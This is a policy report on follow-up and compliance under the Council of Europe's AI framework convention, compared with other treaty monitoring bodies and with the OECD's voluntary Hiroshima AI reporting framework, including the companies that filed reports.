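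This vagueness was partly a choice. A 2020 feasibility study for the Council of Europe listed three advantages of a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves the details to governments. It would avoid detailed obligations that might be premature, make states more willing to join, and avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation. Stoyanova argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak, since governments must interpret them consistently with human rights law. But she acknowledges that human rights law does not yet have very precise standards for AI. So for now, anyone assessing Ruritania's report would have little to measure it against.

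### The choice over private companies

Most advanced AI comes from private companies that are not acting for any government. Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to address the risks from these companies' activities "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention. A Party can apply the convention's principles and obligations to the companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change its declaration at any time.

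Earlier drafts of the convention were stricter. Stoyanova compared the published versions and found that the first ones covered AI activities by both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to human review. Neither provision remained in the July 2023 draft. Civil society groups blamed the influence of non-member states such as the United States. That is plausible, but the records are closed, so it is difficult to show which government asked for which changes.

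Three declarations appear in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl.

| | Made | Approach to private companies | Law named |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15 May 2026, on ratifying | Apply the convention's principles and obligations | The EU's AI Act, with other EU law contributing |
| Norway | 5 September 2024, on signing | Apply the convention's principles and obligations | None |
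| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, on signing | Take other appropriate measures | None |

The EU's declaration is the most useful for follow-up because it names a law, the AI Act, which anyone can compare with the convention and ask about the gaps. The declaration covers only companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU. Norway makes the same promise in one sentence but names no law. Ukraine's declaration mostly repeats the treaty's wording, so other governments learn which approach it has chosen but not what it plans to do. Ukraine also declared that the convention will not apply in territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control there.

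Ukraine's choice looks weaker than Norway's, but the difference may be small. Stoyanova finds the two approaches hard to tell apart because, according to the explanatory report, Parties do not necessarily need new legislation for private companies and may use administrative or voluntary measures. A government could pass a strict law as one of its "other appropriate measures", or choose to apply the convention's principles but do so lightly. The drafters expected governments that take other measures to develop their approaches over time. Periodic reports would be a natural place to check whether they have, although the convention does not require the Conference to ask.

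The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, have no declaration in the database and can wait until they ratify to make one. Until those governments decide, nobody knows how, or how much, the convention would affect many of the world's largest AI companies.

### What the reports can leave out

The convention doesn't cover national defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's work generally. A Party also doesn't have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

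The national security exception depends on what a system is used for. If Ruritania's intelligence service and its tax office use the same software, the convention still covers the tax office's use. It also covers ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake. But it has no procedure for testing a government's claim that a use of AI is a national security matter. Under the Council of the European Union's draft decision, the European Commission should not discuss national security uses of AI at the Conference or take positions on them.

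The convention also exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An advanced model that a company is still testing in its own laboratory would therefore usually fall outside the convention. Once the company makes it available, the model should in principle comply, including in how the company designed and developed it. Under Article 25, Parties are still to share useful information, as appropriate, about risks that have arisen in research, so the Conference could hear about a danger in an unreleased model before the convention's other duties applied to it.

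### What happens after a report arrives

The convention provides for no further step after a government submits its report under Article 24. Neither that article nor Article 23 assigns anyone to check the report, question the government about it or publish an assessment. The Conference could add such a step when it decides on the reporting process, perhaps modelled on the expert review and questioning under the Paris Agreement.

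The convention also has no procedure for starting an examination of a particular Party. The secretariat only assists the Conference, and no article allows it to refer a government to the Conference for failing to send a report. Members of the public have no right to complain to the Conference, as they can to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee. An organisation could perhaps criticise a Party at a public hearing, if the Conference held one, but the Conference would not have to respond.

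Another government could raise Ruritania's conduct when the Parties meet to identify problems with the convention. The Parties could then discuss it, but the convention does not provide for a formal finding. Whether Ruritania could block a recommendation about itself depends on voting rules that nobody has written yet.

Article 29 of the convention covers disputes between Parties. Suppose a Party believes that an AI system used by the border police of neighbouring Ruritania discriminates against its citizens. The two governments must seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, which may include the Conference. The explanatory report adds that they can turn to the Conference only "by mutual consent", so Ruritania could refuse, and that the Conference's role would be consultative and non-binding. The two governments could agree to go to arbitration or to court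 instead, but the convention does not let the neighbour insist on either.

### Independent oversight at home

Article 26, the only article of the convention that mentions compliance, requires each Party to set up or designate at least one national mechanism to oversee compliance with the convention's obligations. These mechanisms must work independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources they need. This duty is separate from the duty to report to the Conference and goes further, because someone other than the government has to look at what is happening.

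Parties do not need to create a new agency. Ruritania could give the task to its data protection authority, an equality body or a national human rights institution, or divide it among them and help them cooperate. Under the explanatory report, whoever does the task should be sufficiently distant from the relevant people in government and parliament, but oversight units inside government bodies that assess or supervise AI are also acceptable. A unit that answers to the minister responsible for promoting AI might not meet even this generous standard of independence.

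Residents also have to seek help from national authorities. Under Article 14, each Party must give people an effective way to complain to the competent authorities when an AI system has violated their human rights, to the extent that the Party's international obligations require remedies. If the border police's system wrongly flagged a Ruritanian, that person would complain to the Ruritanian authorities.

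Oversight will be stronger in some countries than in others, because the convention does not specify powers such as fining a company or ordering it to withdraw a system. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the AI Act's enforcement system, which includes fines, as fully consistent with the convention's requirements. A Party without such a law could designate an existing body and give it more modest powers, as long as these were enough for the task.

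The convention creates no formal link between the national oversight bodies and the Conference. Ruritania's data protection authority has no duty to send its findings to the other Parties, who might hear only the government's version. The Conference could partly fix this when it designs the report, for example by asking each government to attach its oversight body's assessment.

### Waiting for ratifications

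All of this depends on the convention entering into force. As of early December 2026, the European Union appeared to be the only one of the 21 signatories to have ratified it. As of mid-October, the most recent change in Overheid.nl's log of the treaty was Albania's signature in June.

Some published accounts misstate the convention's status. In an update dated August 2025, Werner (2024), in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, announced that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. He listed the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified. None of these four had, and France had not signed. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) is more accurate but describes the EU as the convention's "first Party", although the EU will become a Party only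 when the treaty enters into force.

The convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. These are harder to find because the EU decided to join alone. Its 27 member states are therefore not expected to ratify, and none has signed. That leaves the Council of Europe's 19 other members, of which 15 have signed, to provide at least three. The fourth could come from another of these members or from one of the five signatories outside the organisation (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay).

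Ratification can come long after signature, as Switzerland shows. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and signed it the following month. But the public consultation on the necessary changes to Swiss law is not due until spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Swiss communications office, OFCOM. So even a government that wants to join may not be among the first Parties.

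The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts with the fifth qualifying ratification. If that ratification arrives on 15 January 2027, the three months end on 15 April and the convention enters into force on 1 May 2027. The Conference then has until 1 May 2028 to adopt its rules of procedure, and the first five Parties have until 1 May 2029 to submit their first reports. If the Conference takes the full year to adopt its rules, those Parties may have only a year left to write reports in the format it chooses.

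Even if the four ratifications still needed all came in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027, and no report would be due until April 2029. Governments that join later have their own deadlines. One that ratified on 10 September 2027, for example, would become a Party on 1 January 2028 and owe its first report by 1 January 2030. The convention sets no date for second reports.

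## Could the Conference of the Parties grow into a compliance committee?

The AI convention does not create a body to examine individual governments, but it does not stop the Parties from setting one up. Practice under other Council of Europe treaties suggests that they might. The committees under the cybercrime and wildlife treaties regularly assess individual countries, although neither treaty sets out a procedure for doing so.

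### From consultations to country assessments

The Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, requires its Parties to outlaw offences such as hacking and to give their police powers to obtain electronic evidence. Under Article 46, the Parties consult periodically on how well the treaty is working, on new developments and on possible changes to the text, but the article does not mention assessing countries.

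The Parties to the Cybercrime Convention consult through the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which decided in 2011 to assess all of them, a few articles at a time. The committee sends every Party the same questionnaire, compares the answers with the treaty and adopts a report with conclusions and recommendations. The first report, in 2012, covered powers to make companies preserve data before it disappears. A 2014 report covered how governments help each other's criminal investigations, and in 2015 the committee returned to data preservation to see what had changed. Governments assess one another without independent experts, and the committee cannot impose penalties.

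The drafters of the AI convention evidently worked from Article 46. A working draft that the Council of Europe (2023) issued in July repeats several of the article's phrases exactly, including "significant legal, policy or technological developments". The final text goes further than Article 46 on most points.

| | Cybercrime Convention, Article 46 | AI convention, Articles 23 and 24 |
|---|---|---|
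| Duty to consult | Periodically, "as appropriate" | Periodically, without that qualification |
| Problems | Identify problems and the effects of declarations and reservations | Nearly the same words |
| Information | Exchange it on legal, policy or technological developments | Nearly the same words |
| Changes to the treaty | Consider supplementing or amending it | Nearly the same words |
| Recommendations | Not mentioned | Specific recommendations on interpretation and application |
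| Public hearings | Not mentioned | Where appropriate |
| Reports by each Party | Not mentioned | Within two years, then periodically |
| Rules of procedure | Not mentioned | By consensus, within twelve months |

If "the identification of any problems" was enough to support country assessments on cybercrime, it is probably enough to support them on AI. The AI Conference will also be entitled to national reports, while the cybercrime committee had to start by asking for information.

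The cybercrime committee had other advantages, though. Its standards are fairly easy to check, because a country's law either lets the police order a company to preserve data or it doesn't. Each government also needed the others to comply. A French investigator chasing a fraudster may need data from a server in Ruritania, so France has a practical reason to care about Ruritanian law. France gains much less if Ruritania tests its benefits software for bias. Even so, the committee took more than eight years after the treaty entered into force in 2004 to adopt its first assessment.

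The practice later became part of treaty law. A second protocol to the Cybercrime Convention, which opened for signature in 2022, requires its Parties to assess periodically how they are using and implementing it, under the committee's existing rules of procedure. By then governments had been undergoing assessments for a decade, which probably made the requirement easier to accept in a binding text.

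### Complaints about wildlife

The Bern Convention of 1979 protects European wildlife and habitats. Its Standing Committee, made up of representatives of the Parties, runs a case-file system, and anyone can start the process by sending a complaint. The secretariat asks the government for a reply, and a smaller bureau decides whether the complaint needs further attention. The Standing Committee can then open a file, send an expert to the site if the government agrees, and recommend what the country should do. It usually keeps the file open until it is satisfied with the country's response.

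The Standing Committee of the Bern Convention built its public complaints procedure on the general tasks the treaty gives it, although no article provides for such complaints. The nearest legal basis is Article 14, which makes the committee "responsible for following the application of this Convention" and lets it make recommendations to the Parties. Under Article 18, it should also help to amicably settle any difficulty in carrying out the treaty.

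In 2016, for example, Albanian environmental groups complained about plans for hydropower dams on the Vjosa, one of Europe's last large free-flowing rivers. Experts visited in 2018, and later that year the Standing Committee recommended that Albania suspend the projects. Albania declared the river a national park in 2023. The committee deserves only part of the credit, since campaigners had also gone to court and won considerable international support. But because of the complaint, the government had to explain itself repeatedly to other governments, which a local protest could not have achieved.

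The Bern Convention is a less exact precedent than the Budapest Convention. Bern's Standing Committee had an express responsibility to follow how Parties apply the treaty, whereas the AI convention only requires Parties to consult. A government that disliked public complaints could cite that difference to object to them.

### Treaties that create their own monitors

Governments have written independent monitoring into the treaty when they wanted it. The Council of Europe's 2005 convention on human trafficking created GRETA, a group of ten to fifteen experts who serve in a personal capacity. GRETA evaluates every Party in rounds. It sends questionnaires, can ask non-governmental organisations for information, and can visit the country. The government comments on a draft, but the experts decide what the final report says and publish it with the government's comments. A separate committee of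 governments can then adopt recommendations based on the report.

The 2011 Istanbul Convention, on violence against women and domestic violence, set up a similar group called GREVIO. GREVIO can also open a special inquiry, without waiting for the next round of reports, if it receives reliable information about a serious, massive or persistent pattern of violence.

These treaties weaken the case for reading a strong monitoring system into the AI convention. The negotiators could have copied either of two expert bodies in the Council of Europe but did not, so a reluctant government could argue that they meant to do without one. That argument is much weaker against a questionnaire and a discussion among governments, which require neither an independent body nor a right to make visits. The cybercrime committee works in roughly this way.

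### What negotiators added and removed

Four drafts show how the follow-up clause developed. The first, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was a restricted document dated June 2022 and proposed by the chair of the negotiating committee. It provided for a "Consultation of the Parties", which could express an opinion on any question about the convention's interpretation or application.

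The 2022 draft also let the Parties revise a shared method for assessing the risks of AI systems, which would have made follow-up much more concrete. The method was to appear in an appendix, and each government would have had to base its own method on it. Revisions required unanimity and would have taken effect thirty days after the Secretary General was notified, without a new round of ratifications. The draft also banned certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring. A reviewer could have checked a government's conduct against those bans far more easily than against the broad duties in the final text.

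The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in January, no longer contained the appendix or the list of bans. The Council of Europe kept the idea of a common method outside the treaty, in HUDERIA, its guidance on assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA is not binding, so the Conference cannot find a Party at fault for ignoring it.

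In July 2023 the body became the Conference of the Parties, and the drafters replaced its power to express opinions on interpretation with the weaker one of "considering matters". They added the friendly settlement of disputes to its tasks. They also added "by consensus" after the sentence on rules of procedure, in square brackets to show that the wording was still under negotiation.

In the next draft, dated 18 December 2023, the brackets around "by consensus" were gone (Council of Europe, 2023). New brackets surrounded a power to make specific recommendations and a clause on getting help from experts, both of which were kept in the treaty. The draft also added public hearings. Its article on disputes no longer mentioned arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but this changed little because both governments would have had to agree to use either.

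The December draft had no article on national reports. Negotiators added the reporting duty in Article 24 and the twelve-month deadline for the rules of procedure only in the last months of the talks. The records are closed, so it is hard to know who pressed for them. These additions show that the follow-up provisions were not simply weakened over time, although other parts of the convention were. None of the four drafts includes an independent expert committee or a public complaints procedure, so negotiators did not drop either from the text at a late stage.

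In the December draft, the secretariat suggested giving the European Union one vote for each member state that was itself a Party to the convention. Because the EU is joining alone, that formula would now give it no votes instead of the 27 it wants. The treaty left open how many votes the EU would have.

Civil society groups campaigned mainly on what the treaty would cover. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) summarises a joint statement of July 2023 in which they called for a broad scope and opposed blanket exemptions for national defence and national security. In the copy from Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a digital rights group, they also say that the convention should respect rights in existing treaties and not turn them into "mere principles". The groups largely lost on both exemptions. This also limits follow-up, because the Conference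 can hardly ask for reports on activities the convention doesn't cover.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, received the draft late, on 20 March 2024, and backed it on 18 April by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention a month later.

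### What the Parties could do without an amendment

The Conference decides the format and process for national reports, so it could send every Party the same questions, publish the answers, and set aside time to discuss each country. A small working group of governments could read the reports beforehand and suggest questions. The Conference could also follow the cybercrime committee's example and examine one subject at a time, such as how people challenge decisions that officials made with AI. A shared subject would let it compare countries, which is difficult when each government chooses its own topics.

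Public hearings could bring in information that governments leave out. An organisation might describe how a welfare system works in practice, and the Conference could then ask the government about it. The Conference would probably need the Committee of Ministers' support to get expert help, and that support may depend on the cost.

It is less clear that the Conference could create a complaints procedure like the Bern Convention's. The secretariat could pass on letters from the public, and the Conference could discuss them as possible problems with the convention. But a Party would have no duty to reply and could fairly argue that nobody had mentioned complaints when it joined.

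New obligations require an amendment to the treaty. The Conference could not use its rules of procedure to make governments accept visits or obey its findings, or to take away their rights under the treaty for neglecting their duties. It also could not create a body like GRETA with powers over the Parties. An amendment needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers and then takes effect only once every Party has accepted it, so one slow parliament could delay it for everyone. This rule was in all four drafts and remained in the final treaty.

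A protocol to the convention would be a separate treaty that binds only the governments that join it, so parties that wanted expert monitoring could accept it without waiting for the others. But the governments that most need monitoring would be the least likely to join.

### Getting everyone to agree on the rules

Unlike the cybercrime committee, the AI Conference is required by treaty to agree its rules by consensus, so a single Party could insist on rules that allow little more than an exchange of reports.

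Consensus on a compliance procedure may be easier to reach at first than it looks. If the treaty enters into force with five Parties, only five have to agree, and governments that ratify early are likely to be among the more committed. Those that join later will find the rules already in place. The first Parties could also let the Conference take later decisions by majority vote, so that they would need consensus to adopt the procedure but not each time they discussed a difficult report.

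The first Parties may still choose to be cautious, because they will want countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan to ratify, and strict reviews could deter those countries. Governments have been wary even of guidance. At the final meeting of the committee that negotiated the treaty, in November 2025, delegations supported more work on HUDERIA but recalled its "non-binding and inspirational character", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025).

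A common questionnaire and a discussion of each country's report therefore seem achievable, and the Parties could build on them as the cybercrime committee did. An independent committee that hears complaints and makes formal findings seems unlikely in the first few years. If changes to the rules also need consensus, waiting will make them harder to adopt, because each new Party is one more government that has to agree.

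### The steering committee in the meantime

Until the Conference exists, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) looks after the convention. The Committee of Ministers set up CDNET in November 2025. All 46 member states of the Council of Europe can vote in it, whether or not they have signed the convention. The European Union, the only signatory known to have ratified, can attend but not vote, though each of its member states can.

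The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) calls CDNET the "custodian" of the convention, a modest role in which it follows and promotes signatures and ratifications. CDNET also has eleven pieces of work to deliver by the end of 2027. Seven concern HUDERIA, and none is a set of draft rules for the Conference or a format for national reports. CDNET also has a general instruction to examine from time to time how useful the conventions in its charge are, but not whether a particular country is complying with them.

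CDNET's first meeting, in April 2026, reflected these priorities. According to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026), North Macedonia announced a signing ceremony, the EU said it expected to finish ratifying within about a month, and Moldova, Canada and Israel described efforts to speed up their ratifications. Most of the detailed work was on HUDERIA, including guidance on how to consult affected people and how public bodies should buy AI systems. The agenda had no item on the Conference's rules or national reports.

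The meeting also showed how a single objection can delay a committee's decision. Türkiye opposed observer status for the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The committee accepted the objection, but the Netherlands had the matter reopened the next day. Members then could not agree unanimously even on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, so they postponed that decision until June. Most applications succeeded, with 34 other organisations admitted at the same meeting. But rules for examining governments are likely to be more contentious than observer status.

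The second meeting, in October 2026, had 170 participants. According to the Council of Europe, the meeting's main result was the adoption of two more parts of HUDERIA, on involving stakeholders and on who is responsible for what in an AI project. Officials may be working informally on rules for the Conference, but CDNET's work programme does not require them to.

HUDERIA could still be useful preparation. By June 2027 CDNET is due to set up an online platform where governments and others share their experience of applying it. If enough of them use it, the Conference could base its reporting questions on it, which would make the answers easier to compare. Governments would still be free to use another method.

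The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists CDNET's next full meeting for 6–8 April 2027, less than a week after the earliest date on which the convention could now enter into force. If draft rules were presented at that meeting, the first Parties could negotiate from a draft well before their twelve months run out, rather than having to write the rules from scratch.

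## How does the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework work, and what has it produced?

The OECD has been collecting reports on the Hiroshima code since February 2025, while the Council of Europe's Conference of the Parties still has to design its own reports. In the first round, the OECD asked every organisation the same questions. It publishes the answers in full but does not check whether they are true.

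### From eleven actions to 39 questions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers voluntary guidance to developers of "the most advanced AI systems". In short, its eleven actions are to

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life
2. deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release
3. publish what systems can and cannot do, and what they are suitable for
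4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers
5. adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks
6. invest in security, including against insiders
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks
8. prioritise research on safety and on risks to society
9. prioritise AI that addresses problems such as climate change and poor health
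10. help develop international technical standards, and use them
11. manage training data well and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Some of these actions are quite specific. Under the first, developers should consider whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or make copies of itself. But the G7 softened much of the text with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible", and it set no thresholds or deadlines. A developer that decides watermarks are not yet feasible has arguably still followed the code. The G7 meant the code as guidance while governments worked out more lasting rules.

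The G7 also promised in the code to develop monitoring tools "to help organizations stay accountable". Its ministers repeated the promise at Trento in March 2024, when they spoke of monitoring how organisations that voluntarily commit to the code apply it. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, quotes their statement. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with outside experts and tested it between July and September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025.

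The G7's language has since become milder. In December 2025, G7 ministers still credited the framework with "reinforcing accountability" through voluntary action (G7, 2025). In May 2026, they praised it as a platform for "coherence" between different approaches to assessing and reporting risks, but didn't mention monitoring or accountability in their passage on it (G7, 2026). The new wording may not signal a change of policy, because the OECD (2026) had announced only a day earlier that the framework contributes to monitoring the code.

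The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD labelled each section with the actions it relates to.

| Section | Questions | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risks and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Public reporting on AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
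| Governance and incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Benefits to people and the world | 4 | 9 |

Some of the OECD's questions repeat the code almost word for word. For example, Action 6 includes having a programme to detect insider threats, and the OECD asks whether the organisation has one. The questionnaire omits other parts of the code, including its references to chemical weapons and models that copy themselves. It asks instead how an organisation defines and classifies risks, so a developer could complete it without mentioning either danger. Organisations answer in their own words and at any length, except for one yes-or-no question about incident reports.

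### One report from start to finish

A company can report under the framework if its country belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD, or has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. These conditions appear in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the fullest independent study of the framework so far, by researchers at two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The study lists 13 countries whose governments publicly support the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) but whose companies may not report, among them Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. China does not appear to meet any of the conditions either, which would exclude all of its AI developers.

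The OECD does not seem to test how advanced an applicant's AI is. Fayston Preparatory School, a school in South Korea, has reported twice.

The Ruritanian company fills in the questionnaire online and confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff then check that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may also ask for supporting information that the OECD will not publish, but they "will not assess or verify the substance" of the report. The OECD also states above its public list of reports that it does not review, screen or verify content before publication and that organisations alone are responsible for what they submit.

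The OECD then publishes the full report on its AI website. If the company has also committed to the code, the OECD lists it under the "HAIP Brand" with its name and logo. The OECD warns that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, but a hospital that sees the logo in a sales brochure could easily mistake it for one.

The OECD publishes a company's answers even if they are vague. Organisations must answer every question, but this rule is easy to satisfy because "not applicable" and a link to the company's own website both seem to count as answers. A company that never reports faces no consequences, because reporting is voluntary.

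The pilot rules are clear only about outdated reports. Organisations must complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months, and the OECD may remove those that do not from the brand page. It may also remove an organisation that ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its own report. The last ground could matter a great deal because it covers a company's conduct as well as its reporting. But the pilot rules contain no procedure for investigating a company, and no way for an employee or a customer to report one.

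It is also uncertain whether the annual rule still applies. When the OECD launched the second version of the framework in May 2026, it only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by 30 November 2026, when all nine reports were more than a year old. Those reports remain on the public list with their dates, but the list is separate from the brand page, so their presence there does not prove that the OECD has ignored its own rule.

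### Who reported in the first round

The OECD's 2025 paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers only 20 of the 25 first-round reports, although the OECD describes all 25 as analysed in it. The first batch, which the OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, contained 19 reports. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, added one in May 2025. The other five arrived between October and December, after the OECD had published its analysis in September.

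Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 reports available by late November 2025, all except the one from the Indian company Infosys. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. No French, British or Italian organisation reported that year, although all three countries belong to the G7.

Several of the largest developers took part. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that promised to report when the framework was launched, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 13 did so within the year. Amazon was the last to publish, at the end of October, after a first deadline in mid-April.

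Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI did not report. More than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to design the framework did not report either. That is a poor reporting rate for the organisations that knew the framework best, although some may not develop AI themselves.

Some of the absent companies were publishing similar information elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, described Meta's safety framework as relatively comprehensive and noted that xAI had begun to share more about how it assesses risks. Meta and xAI could have answered many of the OECD's questions from existing documents, so they probably didn't stay out for lack of material.

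### What the OECD learned from the reports

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the September 2025 analysis in ten findings. Organisations approached risk very differently. Larger technology companies tended to consider risks to society as a whole and used more advanced evaluation methods, while others concentrated on particular applications. Many used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Developers of the most capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards.

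Companies that sell to consumers published documents describing their models, whereas those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed this information in contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had made much progress on watermarks or other technical ways to mark content. Organisations commonly dealt with universities and governments, but less often with civil society.

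In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, an article on the analysis for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely, which he put down partly to the unstructured questionnaire. He also saw signs that EU legislation was shaping how companies govern AI, even under a voluntary G7 scheme.

All of this describes what organisations wrote about themselves, which the OECD did not always make clear. Its press release on the analysis (OECD, 2025) began by saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Nobody had verified the reports, so the OECD knew only that developers said they were taking such steps.

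### Two answers to the same question

The OECD first asks organisations how they define or classify the risks of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic filed very different answers within ten minutes of each other on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's Preparedness Framework, under which a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development. OpenAI also explains how it sorts risks into acceptable, needing mitigation and unacceptable, and lists eight kinds it considers, from biased outputs to help with biological attacks.

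The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence that refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

A reader couldn't tell from the reports alone whether the two companies worry about the same risks or act on them at similar points. They would have to find the right section of Anthropic's website and work out which parts correspond to OpenAI's answer. The same problem arises with most other questions. When asked how it tests models before release, OpenAI says, for example, that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, examined its GPT-4o model. Anthropic again links to its hub. The answers can be compared directly on the yes-or-no question about using incident reports, but both companies said yes, which tells a reader very little.

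Anthropic had a practical reason to refer to its existing page on several sets of voluntary commitments. Copying the text into the questionnaire would have created a second version to keep up to date. It wrote out some answers in full, such as those on staff training and on how users know they are talking to an AI system.

But links also make it hard to see how a company's practices change, because companies can update the linked pages after filing their reports, and the OECD checks only that the links work. Most of the answers in Anthropic's 2025 report link to the *Voluntary Commitments* part of the hub. The current version of that page describes a framework for complying with SB 53, a California law that had not passed when Anthropic filed the report.

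OpenAI's longer answer has gaps too. It explains the procedure but doesn't identify any model that reached either level, or any release that the company delayed or changed as a result, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI has ever had to follow the procedure. OpenAI's report is 30 pages long and Anthropic's is 10, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. Microsoft's was the longest, at 60.

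### What outsiders make of it

Bogen and colleagues read the reports, surveyed 110 people who work on or with AI, and interviewed some of those involved. They are broadly favourable, calling the framework a significant advance in international AI governance, mainly because the G7 backs it and a wide range of organisations took part. They expect it to help companies learn from one another and business customers compare suppliers.

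They judged the reports themselves much less favourably, finding most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would help a reader judge whether the tests worked. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practice, ten mixed that with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models, so readers would often be comparing different things.

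Bogen and colleagues found that the largest developers, which were under intense public scrutiny and had the staff to answer in detail, sometimes gave less specific information than others and relied on documents they had already published. They also blame the questions, many of which take the form "does your organisation do X?" and so invite a general yes. On privacy, for example, companies confirmed that they had policies but wrote little about what was in them.

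The researchers recruited the study's survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels, so the answers do not represent the industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all reported under the framework, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. The study discloses both facts. Its criticisms suggest that the researchers did not go easy on the donors, though a group without such ties might have pressed harder for outside checks.

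Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mainly Japanese companies. According to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a blog post about the interviews, the companies wrote for different readers. Some wanted to show governments they were ready for regulation, while others wrote for business clients or students looking for jobs. Many said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because legal, technical and management staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. This is perhaps the best evidence that reporting has an effect inside companies. But it comes from volunteers describing their own efforts, and better coordination does not necessarily make an AI system safer.

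Business groups and civil society disagree about how much a voluntary report can achieve. Just before the first deadline, Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) called the framework "a promising potential tool" for coherent global governance and stressed that companies report at their own discretion. Companies operating in many countries would benefit if governments all expected the same kind of disclosure. The civil society group CAIDP also welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step. But in June 2025 it told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give people's rights enough legal protection, and urged them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law and ratify the Council of Europe's convention.

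### Why the reports stay voluntary and unranked

The OECD had little choice but to make the scheme voluntary, given what the G7 had asked for, and it could not have required anyone to answer. It presents the reports as a supplement to regulation, not a substitute for it.

The OECD did have a choice about how demanding to make the scheme. The arguments in its publications for a lighter scheme are mostly about participation. Detailed, standardised questions might discourage organisations from taking part, especially small ones, and a broad definition of advanced AI allows organisations that work with smaller models to join.

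The OECD's account of the analysis also reports broad opposition to ranking. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in June 2025, several participants strongly objected. They argued that scores would discourage companies from taking part and would lead those that did to compete for points instead of reporting problems honestly. A company that admitted its watermarks were easy to remove might score worse than one that kept quiet.

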